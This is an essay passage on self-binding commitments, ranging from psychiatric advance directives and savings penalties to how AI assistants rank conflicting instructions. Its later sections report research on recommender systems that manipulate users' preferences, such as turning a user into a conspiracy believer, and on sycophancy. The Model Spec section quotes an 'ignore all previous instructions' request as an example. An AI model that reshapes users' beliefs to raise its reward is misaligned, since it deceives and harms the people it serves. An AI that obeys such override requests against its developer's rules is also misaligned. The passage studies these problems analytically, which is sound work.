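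The patient writes the directive while well, usually with a clinician. She describes the signs that should trigger it, such as three nights without sleep, and the treatment she wants. When the signs appear and she refuses help, someone has to decide whether she has lost the capacity to refuse. Patients usually write directives to get treatment early, but early in an episode a patient's capacity may be only slightly impaired. If doctors wait until she has clearly lost it, she may already have done herself lasting harm, but if they act at once, they may force treatment on a competent woman who is just having a good week.

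An invented example shows how easily that can happen. Suppose she has a one in twenty chance of starting an episode in any month. Her warning signs appear in 80 per cent of the months when an episode starts and in 10 per cent of the others. Over 100 months, the signs would appear in about four months when an episode starts and in nine or ten when none does, so about seven in ten alarms would be false. The signs are a good reason for a psychiatrist to examine her, but a poor reason to admit her by force without an examination.

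The largest survey of patients' opinions is reported in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021). It used answers from 932 people diagnosed with bipolar disorder, reached through a British charity. Of these, 77 per cent thought it a good idea for a person's care plan to apply even if she no longer agreed with it while ill. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 82 per cent supported the idea, and nearly nine in ten supporters explained that illness distorts their thinking. Of the 565, 62 per cent had been in hospital and a third had been detained.

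Of the 565 people, 12 per cent rejected the idea. Two fifths of this group thought their wishes when ill were still valid, two fifths feared harms such as a loss of rights, and half had practical worries about writing or applying such a directive. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further and calls for an end to all involuntary treatment.

The support is impressive, but the survey probably overstates it. Only about 6 per cent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the questionnaire, and those interested in planning their care were presumably more likely to do so. The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea" and did not mention force. Approving of a directive is also easier than signing one, and in surveys reviewed in *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, only 6 to 10 per cent of people with the disorder had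 made a formal advance refusal of treatment under the Mental Capacity Act. Still, the results count strongly against the assumption that patients see self-binding directives as something doctors want to impose on them.

Under the Dutch Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, in force since 2020, a patient and the clinician responsible for her care can draw up a directive of this kind, called a self-binding declaration. The declaration states when compulsory care should begin and end, what the care may involve and how long it may last. A psychiatrist who is not treating her confirms that she has capacity when she signs. A judge must authorise the care when the time comes, so the decision to use force is not made by the clinician who helped to write the declaration.

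The UK's Mental Health Act 2025 takes a more cautious approach in England and Wales. It introduces advance choice documents, in which people record what they want to happen if they become too ill to decide. Health bodies must tell patients about these documents and help them write one. Clinicians must take the document into account, and need a compelling reason to give a detained patient medication that she validly refused in advance. She can also use it to request early admission, but doctors may still detain her only if she meets the ordinary legal criteria. The document is therefore better at protecting a patient from treatment she has refused than at securing treatment she wants but expects to resist when ill.

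Little is known about whether self-binding directives improve patients' lives. When Gergel and colleagues searched the literature in 2020, they found only three very small interview studies besides legal and ethical analysis. Trials of ordinary psychiatric advance directives are more encouraging. In a French trial published in 2022, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues offered some patients a peer worker, someone who had also been mentally ill, to help them write a directive. Over the next year, 27 per cent of these patients had a compulsory admission, compared with 40 per cent of a control group. But the trial does not show that binding helps, because its directives mostly let patients say how they wished to be treated. A fall in compulsory admissions is also the wrong test of a self-binding directive, since a patient may write one to be admitted sooner. A better trial would measure debts, lost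 jobs, suicide attempts, time spent ill, and whether patients say after recovering that they would sign again.

### Why recovery matters

Someone who recovers from mania can reread her directive, learn what the doctors did, and decide whether she wants the same next time. If she thinks they acted too soon, she can change the warning signs it lists or revoke it, so even a bad first directive does limited harm. After several episodes, she writes her instructions from experience, like the payday borrowers who had learned to predict their own lapses.

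Her approval is imperfect evidence because, like Schelling's Ahab, she gives it after the distress is over. But when she reviews her directive, she has more at stake than Ahab did, because she may have to go through the treatment again. If she renews the directive knowing that, doctors have much better grounds for following it than they had the first time.

Recovery also answers the objection that respect for autonomy extends only to desires a person still has. The patient's long-standing wish to keep her job and her marriage does not disappear during a few weeks of mania, and she will act on it again when she is well. Margo's wish to avoid dementia will not come back. Her doctors can't learn from her whether they interpreted her directive correctly, and if withholding the antibiotics is a mistake, nobody can reverse it.

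This supports giving a self-binding directive more authority after each recovery in which the patient confirms it, and less if she has never tested it. A first directive might authorise only a short admission. For dementia, the equivalent review has to take place before the patient loses capacity, so a doctor should ask her in advance about the hardest case, which is what should happen if she turns out to be happy afterwards.

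## How much room to change course an instruction should leave

A patient with bipolar disorder can limit her first self-binding directive to a short admission, and Alice can limit her instruction in a similar way. Instead of telling her assistant to refuse all fast food, she could allow herself two takeaways a week, require herself to order a day ahead, or let the assistant make an exception if her sister agrees. Each arrangement leaves her later self some freedom, which helps if a real need arises but also makes it easier to give in to a harmful temptation.

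### A model of commitment and flexibility

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, describe someone who knows she will be tempted to overspend but doesn't yet know how much she will need the money. She decides in advance which options to leave open, and later chooses among them once she learns how great the need is, which nobody else can check.

She divides a sum y between spending soon, c, and saving for later, k. Her need, θ, averages 1, and a higher θ makes early spending more valuable. The later self maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where U and W turn money into satisfaction and β is her present bias. The earlier self maximises the expected value of θU(c) + W(k). The two selves agree about how much a given need matters and disagree only because of β.

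If the later self had no present bias (β = 1), the earlier self should leave every option open. If an outsider could observe the later self's need (θ), the earlier self could fix the right amount for each need in advance. But only the later self knows θ, and she is also the one who is tempted.

Amador and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how needs vary, the best rule sets a minimum that the later self must save and lets her choose freely above it. In an invented example, she has 100, U and W are logarithms, β is 0.8, and θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The best rule then makes her save at least 44, so she can spend up to 56.

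| Need (θ) | Spending the earlier self would want | Spending if the later self is free | Spending under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| 1 | 50 | 56 | 56 |
| 1.25 | 56 | 61 | 56 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 65 | 56 |

A later self with need θ spends what the earlier self would want her to spend if the need were θ/β. With a need of 1, she spends as if it were 1.25. Her need could really be that high, so her spending could be justified. With a need above 1.2, she spends as if it were above 1.5, which is higher than any need can be. The earlier self then gains nothing by letting her choose, because she will spend too much whatever her need is. The best limit takes effect a little sooner, from a need of 1, because it has to be right on average for all the needs it affects. Those needs average 1.25, so the limit is 56, the right amount to spend at that need.

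Under the rule, she still overspends by 5 when her need is lowest and goes short by 4 when it is highest. But any change that corrected one of these errors would make others worse.

The minimum should be higher when temptation is stronger. If β were 1/2 in this example, the minimum would be 50 and would bind at every level of need, so the earlier self might as well fix the amount. Freedom to choose is more valuable when needs vary widely. With only two possible needs, Amador and colleagues show that the earlier self should fix a single amount if β is no higher than the smaller need divided by the larger. For needs of 0.8 and 1.2, that means a β of 0.67 or less.

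Their condition is that F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) must not fall as θ rises towards the point where the minimum binds. F(θ) is the probability that the need is below θ, and f(θ) is the density of the need at θ. Roughly, greater needs may be rarer than smaller ones, but their frequency must not drop too abruptly. The condition holds for almost any distribution when β is close to 1. Where it fails, a more complicated rule does better, such as one that removes some options in the middle of the range.

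The earlier self can impose the minimum herself by putting part of her money in an account that she can't open until later. Alice's two takeaways a week work the same way, since she can use them whenever she likes without explaining herself. However, the model assumes that the earlier self knows how biased she will be and how much her needs may vary. If she thinks her β is 0.9 when it is really 0.8, she will leave herself too much freedom.

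### Refusing, complying or waiting a day

Alice's assistant may have to respond to a request without knowing the reason for it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 per cent of her later requests come from temptation and 20 per cent have a good reason. Judged by Alice's preferences when she gave the instruction, refusing a request that comes from temptation gains 5, refusing one that has a good reason loses 30, and complying counts as 0.

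If the assistant refuses every request, the average result is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2. Alice would be better off with no ban, even though four requests in five are temptations.

Now suppose the assistant waits a day and places the order if she still wants it. Ninety per cent of temptations pass within the day, but the delay leaves her 5 worse off when she has a good reason. The average is 0.8 × 0.9 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = +2.6, which is better than either refusing or complying.

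The best response depends on how often she has a good reason. If she has one in a fraction p of cases, refusing yields 5 − 35p and waiting yields 4.5 − 9.5p.

| Share of requests with a good reason | Refuse | Wait a day | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.65 | 4.41 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.50 | 3.55 | 0 |
| 20% | −2.00 | 2.60 | 0 |
| 50% | −12.50 | −0.25 | 0 |

Refusing is best only when p is below about 2 per cent, and complying is best when it is above about 47 per cent. Waiting is best in between, because it stops most temptations and its mistakes do little harm.

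That advantage depends on the delay working as described. With p at 20 per cent, waiting is no better than complying if the delay outlasts only a quarter of temptations, or if it causes a loss of 18 when the reason is good. For a traveller stranded at a service station at midnight, a day's wait is hardly different from a refusal. If every good reason were that urgent and the delay caused the full loss of 30, waiting would yield −2.4, slightly worse than refusing.

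### Waiting periods

Governments already use delays where a hasty choice could be disastrous. Many American states make people wait, in some cases for two weeks, between buying a gun and receiving it. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated in 2017 that these laws reduce gun homicides by about 17 per cent.

In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022) tested whether a delay also makes ordinary choices less short-sighted. They paid 122 online workers $20 each to complete a set of tasks over two one-hour periods. Postponing tasks to the second period usually meant doing more in total. Some workers chose how to divide the tasks as soon as they learned the terms, while others had to wait an hour before choosing. Those who waited assigned about 17 per cent more tasks to the first period. They chose to finish everything in the first period 73 per cent of the time,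 compared with 46 per cent for those who chose immediately.

A third group, who waited an hour before learning the terms, chose much as the people who had not waited did, so an hour's delay alone did not produce this effect. Imas and colleagues conclude that people who already knew the terms used the hour to think about the decision. They repeated the experiment with 72 people in a laboratory, where nobody could use a phone or consult anyone, and the wait had a similar effect. The wait did not improve scores on a reasoning test that participants hadn't known about, so it seems to have helped only with the choice they had in mind.

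Present bias alone can't explain these results, because the first hour of work came just as soon after the choice for people who waited as for people who chose at once. Imas and colleagues also had a group choose an hour ahead, without time to think. Choosing ahead had only about a quarter of the effect of waiting, and even that smaller effect could have been due to chance. If the same holds for food, Alice may benefit more from an enforced pause in the evening than from a quick plan in the morning. But the experiment covered only a few hours of tedious work.

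Imas and colleagues then tried a longer delay at a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon for a bag of flour that gained another bag for each day the customer kept it, up to five. Of the customers who could use the coupon on the day they received it, 25 per cent took the single bag, compared with 9 per cent of those who had to wait until the next day. Part of the difference may have other causes, since customers in the first group were already in the shop and had to trust that it would honour the coupon later. Most people in the delayed group cashed in at four bags rather than holding out for the maximum.

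A delay counters Alice's present bias only if it falls between her decision and the meal. If she must order a day ahead, the burger is worth −1 to her when she orders, as in the earlier example, so she doesn't order it. If the assistant instead waits a day, asks her to confirm and then has the food delivered at once, the burger is again worth +2 when she confirms. The pause may have given her time to think, but her present bias is as strong as before.

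Imas and colleagues leave open how long a wait should be and whether it still works after many uses. Alice faces the same temptation every night, so she may learn to treat the delay as a formality. She may also make a request each afternoon in case she is hungry later.

### Penalties for withdrawing early

A penalty for changing course lets someone with an urgent need act immediately, if she can pay it. So in principle it can separate good reasons from weak ones without anyone having to check them.

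In *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2020) studied how much restriction savers want by having people divide money between an account with free withdrawals and a commitment account. Depending on the group, the commitment account charged 10 per cent for early withdrawals, charged 20 per cent, or did not allow them. In the version the researchers presented in 2012, both accounts paid 22 per cent interest over a year, and savers chose the date on which the commitment account would open.

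When the commitment account paid the same interest as the other account, harsher penalties attracted more money. This suggests that some savers knew they would be tempted. The result also fits the model of Amador and colleagues, because a saver can lock away a minimum and keep the rest available for needs she can't foresee. When the commitment account paid more interest, the severity of the penalty mattered less, probably because the extra interest also attracted people who did not want to be bound.

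Shlomo Benartzi, a behavioural economist at UCLA, reports that in one version of the study, savers put nearly half of their money in the restricted account. This is much higher than the take-up in most of the trials described earlier, perhaps because savers could choose how much to restrict and both accounts paid so well. But the deposits only show what people wanted at the start, not whether the strictest account left them better off.

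Savers often pay a penalty to withdraw money early. In *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, Ambrus and Egorov cite evidence that a major reason is an urgent need for cash, in which case the penalty takes money from someone already short of it. Using the model of Amador and colleagues, they show that such a penalty can still be part of the best contract because it discourages the saver from withdrawing when her need is small.

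Alice could make the penalty rise with each extra takeaway in a month, perhaps from £2 for the first to £5 for the second and £15 for the third. An occasional takeaway for a good reason would then cost her little, while a habit would soon become expensive. The savings experiment compared fixed penalties, so it doesn't directly support a rising scale. A rising scale also doesn't protect people who, like John's savers, choose penalties too weak to change their behaviour. And a rich person may ignore a charge that would keep a poor person from a meal she needs.

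### Bans that nobody can lift early

GAMSTOP, a free service, blocks gamblers in Britain from online gambling companies at their own request. According to GAMSTOP's *History*, they choose a minimum period of six months, one year or five years, and cannot end the exclusion during that time.

Such rigidity makes sense for gambling because hardly anyone has a good reason to place a bet tonight. In the decision example, refusing was best when fewer than about 2 per cent of requests were made for a good reason. The case for refusing is stronger if the urge regularly lasts longer than a day, as it may for a compulsive gambler, because a short delay would stop few bets. A similar ban on a person using her savings would be far more dangerous, because she might need the money for medicine.

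A strict ban can fail if it covers too little. GAMSTOP applies only to companies licensed in Great Britain, so a determined gambler can look for an unlicensed site or go to a betting shop. Healthwell's *Self-exclusion*, a guide from Northern Ireland's education authority, recommends also installing software that blocks gambling on the person's own devices. Someone would have to follow registered gamblers over time to learn how many stop and how many gamble elsewhere.

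### Exceptions and a second person's consent

Refusal would do less harm if the assistant could tell a good reason from an excuse. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, extend the model by letting someone check the later self's need at a cost. If the cost is low enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The later self can do as she likes up to the limit, and if she needs much more, she can ask for a check and receive the amount her verified need justifies.

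In the model, checking every request is never the best policy, however easy it is. Small requests do little damage, so the later self can make them without a check. Checking large requests improves decisions about them and stops someone with a small need from passing it off as a large one.

If checking costs more, the best rule may check only people with middling needs and let those with the greatest needs spend without a check. To stop the middling group from claiming a greater need, the rule has to set unchecked spending so high that even they don't want it. The earlier self must then stick to an outcome that everyone can see is wasteful. Halac and Yared show that if she can't commit to that, the ordinary escape clause is best whenever checking is worthwhile at all.

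Many institutions already work this way. Companies let managers spend up to a budget and ask headquarters for more, and American retirement plans waive the penalty for early withdrawal in listed circumstances. Until 2010, Germany could exceed its borrowing limit if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which a government could claim in almost any bad year. Halac and Yared note that the clause that replaced this one is more precise. It covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must approve both its use and a plan to repay the extra debt.

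Alice could likewise write "unless I'm travelling and nothing else is open", which her assistant can check from her location and the time. "Unless I really need it" would be useless, because she will feel she really needs it every time she is tempted. But precise exceptions miss some situations. In earlier work on government budgets, Halac and Yared observe that a rule can't prescribe a response to every possible shock, so some discretion may be best.

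A second person can decide cases that no written rule covers. Suppose Alice's sister approves 90 per cent of the requests made for a good reason and refuses 80 per cent of those made out of temptation. With the figures from the decision example, her decisions yield 0.8 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 30 = +2.6. This is as good as the one-day delay, and Alice gets an answer in minutes.

The sister's judgement may get worse the more often Alice asks her. If Alice learns which stories persuade her and her sister turns down only half of the temptations, the average falls to +1.4. The sister may also be asleep, tire of being asked, or enjoy the power more than she should. The Russian nobleman had only his wife to ask when his values changed. Naming two people, either of whom can consent, reduces the risk of being trapped, but it also gives a tempted person a second chance to find someone lenient.

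### Expiry dates

An end date limits how long a mistaken instruction can last. If Alice bans fast food for three months, tonight's craving can't undo the ban, but if her values change, she has to wait three months at most. An end date therefore suits someone who expects both passing temptations and slower changes of mind. It also protects them from an instruction they gave in an unusual mood.

How a gambling ban ends matters as much as how long it lasts. If it simply lapses, a gambler can wait for the end date and start again at midnight. To guard against this, GAMSTOP keeps the exclusion in force for another seven years unless she asks to end it. She has to request a code from her account and then telephone during the day, so she can still end the exclusion, but not on impulse in the middle of the night (GAMSTOP, *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?*).

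Automatic renewal has the opposite weakness, because people may stay bound through inertia. Some of the Philippine savers may have done so when they left their money in accounts they were free to empty. Alice's assistant could avoid both problems by asking her to renew or drop the ban at a time when she is usually calm, such as Sunday after breakfast, and keeping it in force for a few more days if she doesn't answer.

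An expiry date works only if the person will still be able to renew the instruction. A dementia directive with a five-year limit might expire just before the patient needed it, so the last version she confirmed while she had capacity should remain in force.

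## AI assistants that take instructions over time

Alice's three-month ban and her Sunday reviews help her only if her assistant keeps refusing after she tells it to stop. Whether it does depends largely on how its developer trained it to handle conflicting instructions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish the rules they train their assistants to follow.

### Why Alice can't bind herself under OpenAI's rules

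OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own firm rules override instructions from developers (the businesses and individuals who build products on its models), and developers' instructions override those from users. When two instructions of the same rank conflict, the assistant should normally follow the later one and ignore the earlier one.

Alice gave both of her instructions as a user, so the assistant should order the burger. She foresaw the second request, but that makes no difference because the ranking gives no extra weight to an instruction about later instructions. Like Parfit's general, she can always cancel her own order to ignore later ones. She couldn't hold the assistant to a day's delay either, since she could cancel it in her next message.

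OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who can politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests but respects her final decision. The assistant may also consider her long-term goals when advising her, but it must not pursue them on its own.

When a later message doesn't clearly replace an earlier one, the assistant should assume that the earlier context still applies if that is plausible given how much time has passed. If Alice makes a vague request for food an hour after her ban, the assistant should still follow the ban, but after a month it has more reason to ask.

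Her ban can also disappear without her withdrawing it. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software drops part of it, prioritising keeping the newest and most relevant material. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this has happened. ChatGPT's memory features might preserve the ban, but the Model Spec covers the model's behaviour, not those features.

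OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company wants its models to follow instructions instead of their own view of what is good for society. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on that view, it would be deciding moral questions for a vast number of people. This is a good reason not to let an assistant impose a diet on someone who never asked for one, but a weaker reason to drop Alice's ban, because the assistant would be enforcing her own standard.

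OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* have since announced new editions of the document, in December 2025 and August 2026, with changes that mainly concern teenagers and questions based on false premises. They announce no change to the order in which instructions apply. The rules in every edition are a target that OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully meet.

### Developers can bind users

In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up the assistant as a mathematics tutor for 14- and 15-year-olds and tells it to give hints, not answers. A student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The assistant should keep giving hints, because the developer's instruction outranks the student's.

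The student may have wanted this when he signed up, just as Alice wanted her assistant to refuse her, but the rule would bind him either way. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out in an open market. Like the rules that Laibson's teachers and employers impose, this market check works only where people soon notice whether a restriction is good for them. A student can tell from his next test, but someone using a diet app can't tell that soon.

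Alice could look for an app whose developer has forbidden it to order fast food. She could also build one, since OpenAI recognises that the same person may be both developer and user. If she wrote the ban into the developer's instructions, it would outrank her request at dinner. She could still open the settings and delete the ban, but that would take several minutes instead of one sentence, and the delay might be enough to stop her on some evenings.

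The workaround suggests that the obstacle isn't technical, because the same model that drops the ban when Alice gives it as a user should enforce it when she gives it as a developer. As an ordinary user, she has no way to rank one instruction above her later ones.

### Agreed limits on what the assistant may do

OpenAI has a separate rule for assistants that carry out long tasks. The user and the assistant must share an understanding of what the assistant may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In OpenAI's example, the assistant proposes a limit of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours before it books a business trip to London. The assistant must keep to these limits even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest, and only the original user or developer can change them.

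This resembles a commitment device, but it restricts the assistant and not Alice. If they agree on £100 a month for food and no fast food, the assistant can't decide that she deserves a treat. Instructions on a restaurant's website can't make it place an order either, because OpenAI's rules give such instructions no authority by default. That protects her against sellers who target her software. A discount sent to Alice herself at ten at night can still lead to an order, because she can change the limits whenever she likes.

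Every such agreement must also have an end date, after which the assistant stops acting until the user confirms a new one. Letting a permission expire is cautious because the assistant can then do less, but when a ban expires, the assistant may do what Alice had forbidden. A rule that made all instructions lapse after a month would therefore protect her from an assistant that had been running too long, while weakening the protection her bans give her against herself.

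OpenAI also warns against limits so narrow that the user has to approve every trivial step, since she may start approving everything automatically. Alice might want the assistant to ask for confirmation before each takeaway, but she could start approving those requests automatically too.

### When the latest request may not count

The ordering rule has limits when a user seems unwell. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user feels wonderful after two nights without sleep, believes he is approaching universal truths, and asks for the next day's cheapest flight to Iceland. The assistant should point out that he has hardly slept and may be making a big decision on impulse, and encourage him to rest and talk to a professional or someone he trusts, instead of looking for flights.

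The assistant sets aside the user's latest wish here, although he gave no earlier instruction. It relies on one message, while a psychiatrist applying a self-binding directive would examine the patient. Some of those messages will be jokes from people with a newborn baby. The rule seems acceptable mainly because a mistake does so little harm, as the user can search for flights himself. It would be much harder to defend if the assistant froze his bank account.

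A user with bipolar disorder might tell the assistant in advance that sleepless nights and sudden travel plans are her warning signs. She could withdraw the instruction during an episode, and under the ordering rule it would then lose its authority. But OpenAI also wants the assistant to interpret requests in light of what it knows about the user, and it would still know her warning signs, which could help it recognise what is happening.

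An assistant can refuse some instructions as soon as a user gives them. In one of OpenAI's examples of how an assistant should respond, a user who hates her body asks how to starve herself without anyone noticing, and the assistant declines and offers other help. An assistant that followed this example would also decline if a woman with anorexia told it to refuse her later requests for food.

### Anthropic's reliance on judgement

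Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies more on the model's judgement than on rules. It says that helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", and that it is not "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Anthropic also wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them.

At dinner these two aims conflict. Alice's deeper intention is presumably to eat well, but she is also an intelligent adult who has decided to have a burger. An assistant with good judgement might remind her, ask what has changed, or just place the order, and she can't tell in advance which it will do. That flexibility is useful for most requests, but someone who wants to rely on a refusal needs to know that the assistant will refuse.

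Anthropic accepts that firm rules sometimes work better, such as when errors are severe, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Anthropic is discussing the rules it gives Claude, but its reasoning also applies to rules that users might set for themselves. The last case fits Alice well, because if sellers know that her assistant will reconsider the ban whenever she sounds sincere, they gain by making her sincerely want a burger.

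### A model in which the agent changes what the principal wants

The assistant has to decide which of Alice's wishes to follow, but it may also have helped to cause them. Doctors and trustees can influence the people they serve too, but an assistant may talk to Alice every day, and its developer may have trained it on how people respond to what it says.

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem, starting from a standard tool called a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step, and the agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

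Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges events. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can receive a different reward depending on her cognitive state when she judges it. The agent's action affects both the next s and the next θ, so it can change how she judges later events.

A policy that is best by one standard may be bad by another. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every standard the person could come to hold. Someone has to choose which standard θ to use to score each step, because the agent can't resolve the ambiguity by calculating more carefully.

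In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores each showing at −100, and does not want to see them even if he later becomes a believer. Once the system has shown him some, he becomes a believer and scores each showing at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original views. If inaction counts as 0, showing him conspiracy theories at every step gives these totals:

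| Number of steps | Judged throughout by Bob as he is now | Judged throughout by Bob as a believer | Each step judged by Bob as he is at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +100 | −100 |
| 2 | −200 | +200 | 0 |
| 3 | −300 | +300 | +100 |
| 10 | −1,000 | +1,000 | +800 |

For H steps, the last column equals −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2). A system that maximizes the total of Bob's satisfaction, as he feels it at each step, will therefore turn him into a believer if it plans more than two steps ahead. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the system treats Bob's opinions as part of the world it can change to raise the total.

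Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a change that most people would welcome. Suppose the system nags Bob to practise the piano, which he hates at first and then loves. His scores match the believer's, so we need some other reason to discount the believer's scores and to call one kind of influence acceptable and the other objectionable. Perhaps the difference, which a reward function doesn't capture, is that the piano player understands what happened to him and would defend it to his former self, while the believer has lost the ability to assess evidence.

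### How far ahead the system plans

Bob is safe from a system that plans only one or two steps ahead, so developers might try to solve the problem by limiting how far ahead systems plan. Carroll and colleagues show that this sometimes works but can also backfire.

A system with a longer planning horizon has more ways to influence people, because some kinds of influence take many steps. It also has more time for later gains to make up for an initial loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that encouraging Alice to eat well gives her 5 units of satisfaction a week. Soothing her worries about her health would bring an initial loss of 20 units in total, because she would resist, but would then give her 7 a week. The extra 2 units a week make up for the loss after ten weeks, so a system that plans a year ahead will soothe her, while one that plans a month ahead will not.

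Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for problems with two cognitive states and a deterministic, one-way change between them. If the person's average satisfaction after the change would be higher than the best she could reach without it, a system that plans far enough ahead and adds up her satisfaction as she feels it has an incentive to change her. It has to plan far ahead because the gain keeps accumulating over the period it considers, until it exceeds the limited loss from changing her.

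With clickbait, planning further ahead helps the reader. Suppose she gets 2 units of value from an ordinary article each day. A sensational headline gives her 3 today but disappoints her, so she trusts the site less and gets only 1 from each later article. The headline gives her more value over one day (3 instead of 2) but less over three days (5 instead of 6). A system that considered only today would choose it, and one that planned three days ahead would not. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring systems with longer horizons.

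A developer therefore can't pick one horizon that is safe for everything. With a long horizon, the system takes into account the harm clickbait does, but it also has a reason to convert Bob.

### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives that a developer might give such a system. Each specifies which of a person's selves should judge what the system does, and each fails in some cases.

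| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment judges that moment | The system gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end judges everything | The system gains by winning her over, and her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start judges everything | It holds her to old standards and can make her later selves miserable |
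| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have become without the system | It can't help her improve on that course, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must leave the course of her preferences unchanged | The system may have almost nothing left that it can do |
| Myopic reward | The person now judges only the next step | The system ignores delayed harm and is less capable |
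| Privileged reward | One chosen standard judges everything | Somebody has to choose the standard, and pursuing it may turn her into someone who rejects it |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction passes |

Real-time reward judges each moment by the person's wishes at that moment, much like the view that the latest wish governs. Final reward goes further and uses the person's last wishes to judge everything that happened to their earlier selves. It rewards an agent for converting Bob even in a single step, because Bob is already a believer when he scores that step. Carroll and colleagues think that a common way of training language models comes close to this. People compare a model's answers after reading them, so the model can gain by flattering or misleading them before they judge. The researchers suggest that this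 helps to explain sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. The training only loosely matches final reward, since most people who rate answers change their minds about one reply rather than about their values.

Initial reward comes closest to letting the earlier commitment govern. It can still give the system a reason to influence people, even though their later opinions don't affect the score. If Bob is already a believer when the system first learns his preferences, it will try to keep him one, and to convert him again if he drifts back to his old views by chance. Asking him again every month may not help, because by then he will say that he likes being a believer.

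The same objective can also push someone away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a young man who longs to be a poet. Their Derek wants this even if it won't make him happy, so a system that serves his initial wish encourages him until he succeeds. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and scores each further step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because only the young Derek's opinion counts.

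Setting β to 1 is a form of privileged reward, since it applies one corrected standard throughout. This seems reasonable for fast food, where Alice has said which of her impulses she considers mistakes, but it gives little guidance when the assistant is helping her decide what to believe or whom to marry.

The two objectives that refer to a life without the system are meant to avoid these choices by using a person's natural development as the standard. Carroll and colleagues object that natural development isn't always good. Someone who uses a therapy chatbot wants it to change how he thinks, and one that had no effect on his thinking would be useless to him. If Alice has used an assistant every day for five years, it is also hard to say what she would have wanted without one.

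### A rule that every possible self must accept

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy passes the test if every self the person could become, judging the whole course of events, finds it at least as good as what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it cannot improve for any self without making another worse off. This resembles Caliendo and Findley's test that every self must prefer an arrangement, but it also counts the judgments of selves who would exist only if the system created them.

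A system that followed the rule would leave Bob alone, because his present self objects to all conspiracy theories. But the rule would also forbid nagging him to play the piano if he hates it now, which is why Carroll and colleagues call it overly conservative. They suggest that if no action a system could take is acceptable to every self, developers might ask whether to build it.

The outcome also depends on what would happen if the assistant did nothing. Suppose Alice would order tonight's burger herself. A refusal that kept her from getting it would then fail the test, because this evening's Alice would lose a meal worth 2 to her, while ordering it would pass because it changes nothing. If she would otherwise go without, ordering the burger would fail, because this morning's Alice values it at −1, and refusing would pass. For a single evening, the option that passes is the one that leads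 to what would have happened anyway.

The rule is more useful for a standing arrangement. All of Alice's selves prefer four refusals in a row to four burgers, so if she would otherwise give in every evening, a ban that actually held would satisfy the rule. This gives a developer one argument for letting users bind themselves against recurring temptations, but none for helping them do so on a single occasion.

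None of the eight objectives has a natural place for Alice's original instruction. She expressed a preference for salad and also told the assistant which of her later wishes to disregard. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such preferences directly, because its reward functions score events and not changes from one reward function to another. They suggest extending the model so that a person can score those changes too. Bob could then give a large negative score to becoming a believer, and a reluctant pianist could give a positive one to learning to love practice. Each score would still reflect only the person's opinion at one time, which might be wrong, but the system would at least have to take it into account.

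Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has complete information about every standard a person might come to hold and how its actions would change her. Real systems have to estimate both, but more information would not remove the difficulty, which arises in the paper's examples even when the information is complete. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept very cautious systems or make contestable judgements about which kinds of influence are legitimate. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled which kinds are legitimate.

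### Learning from impulsive use

Even an assistant that doesn't plan ahead can serve the wrong set of a person's preferences if it learns from moments when those preferences guide what the person does. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, models a platform that aims to benefit its users but can observe only how much they use it. Each user has two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one that looks ahead, and either may determine whether the user continues.

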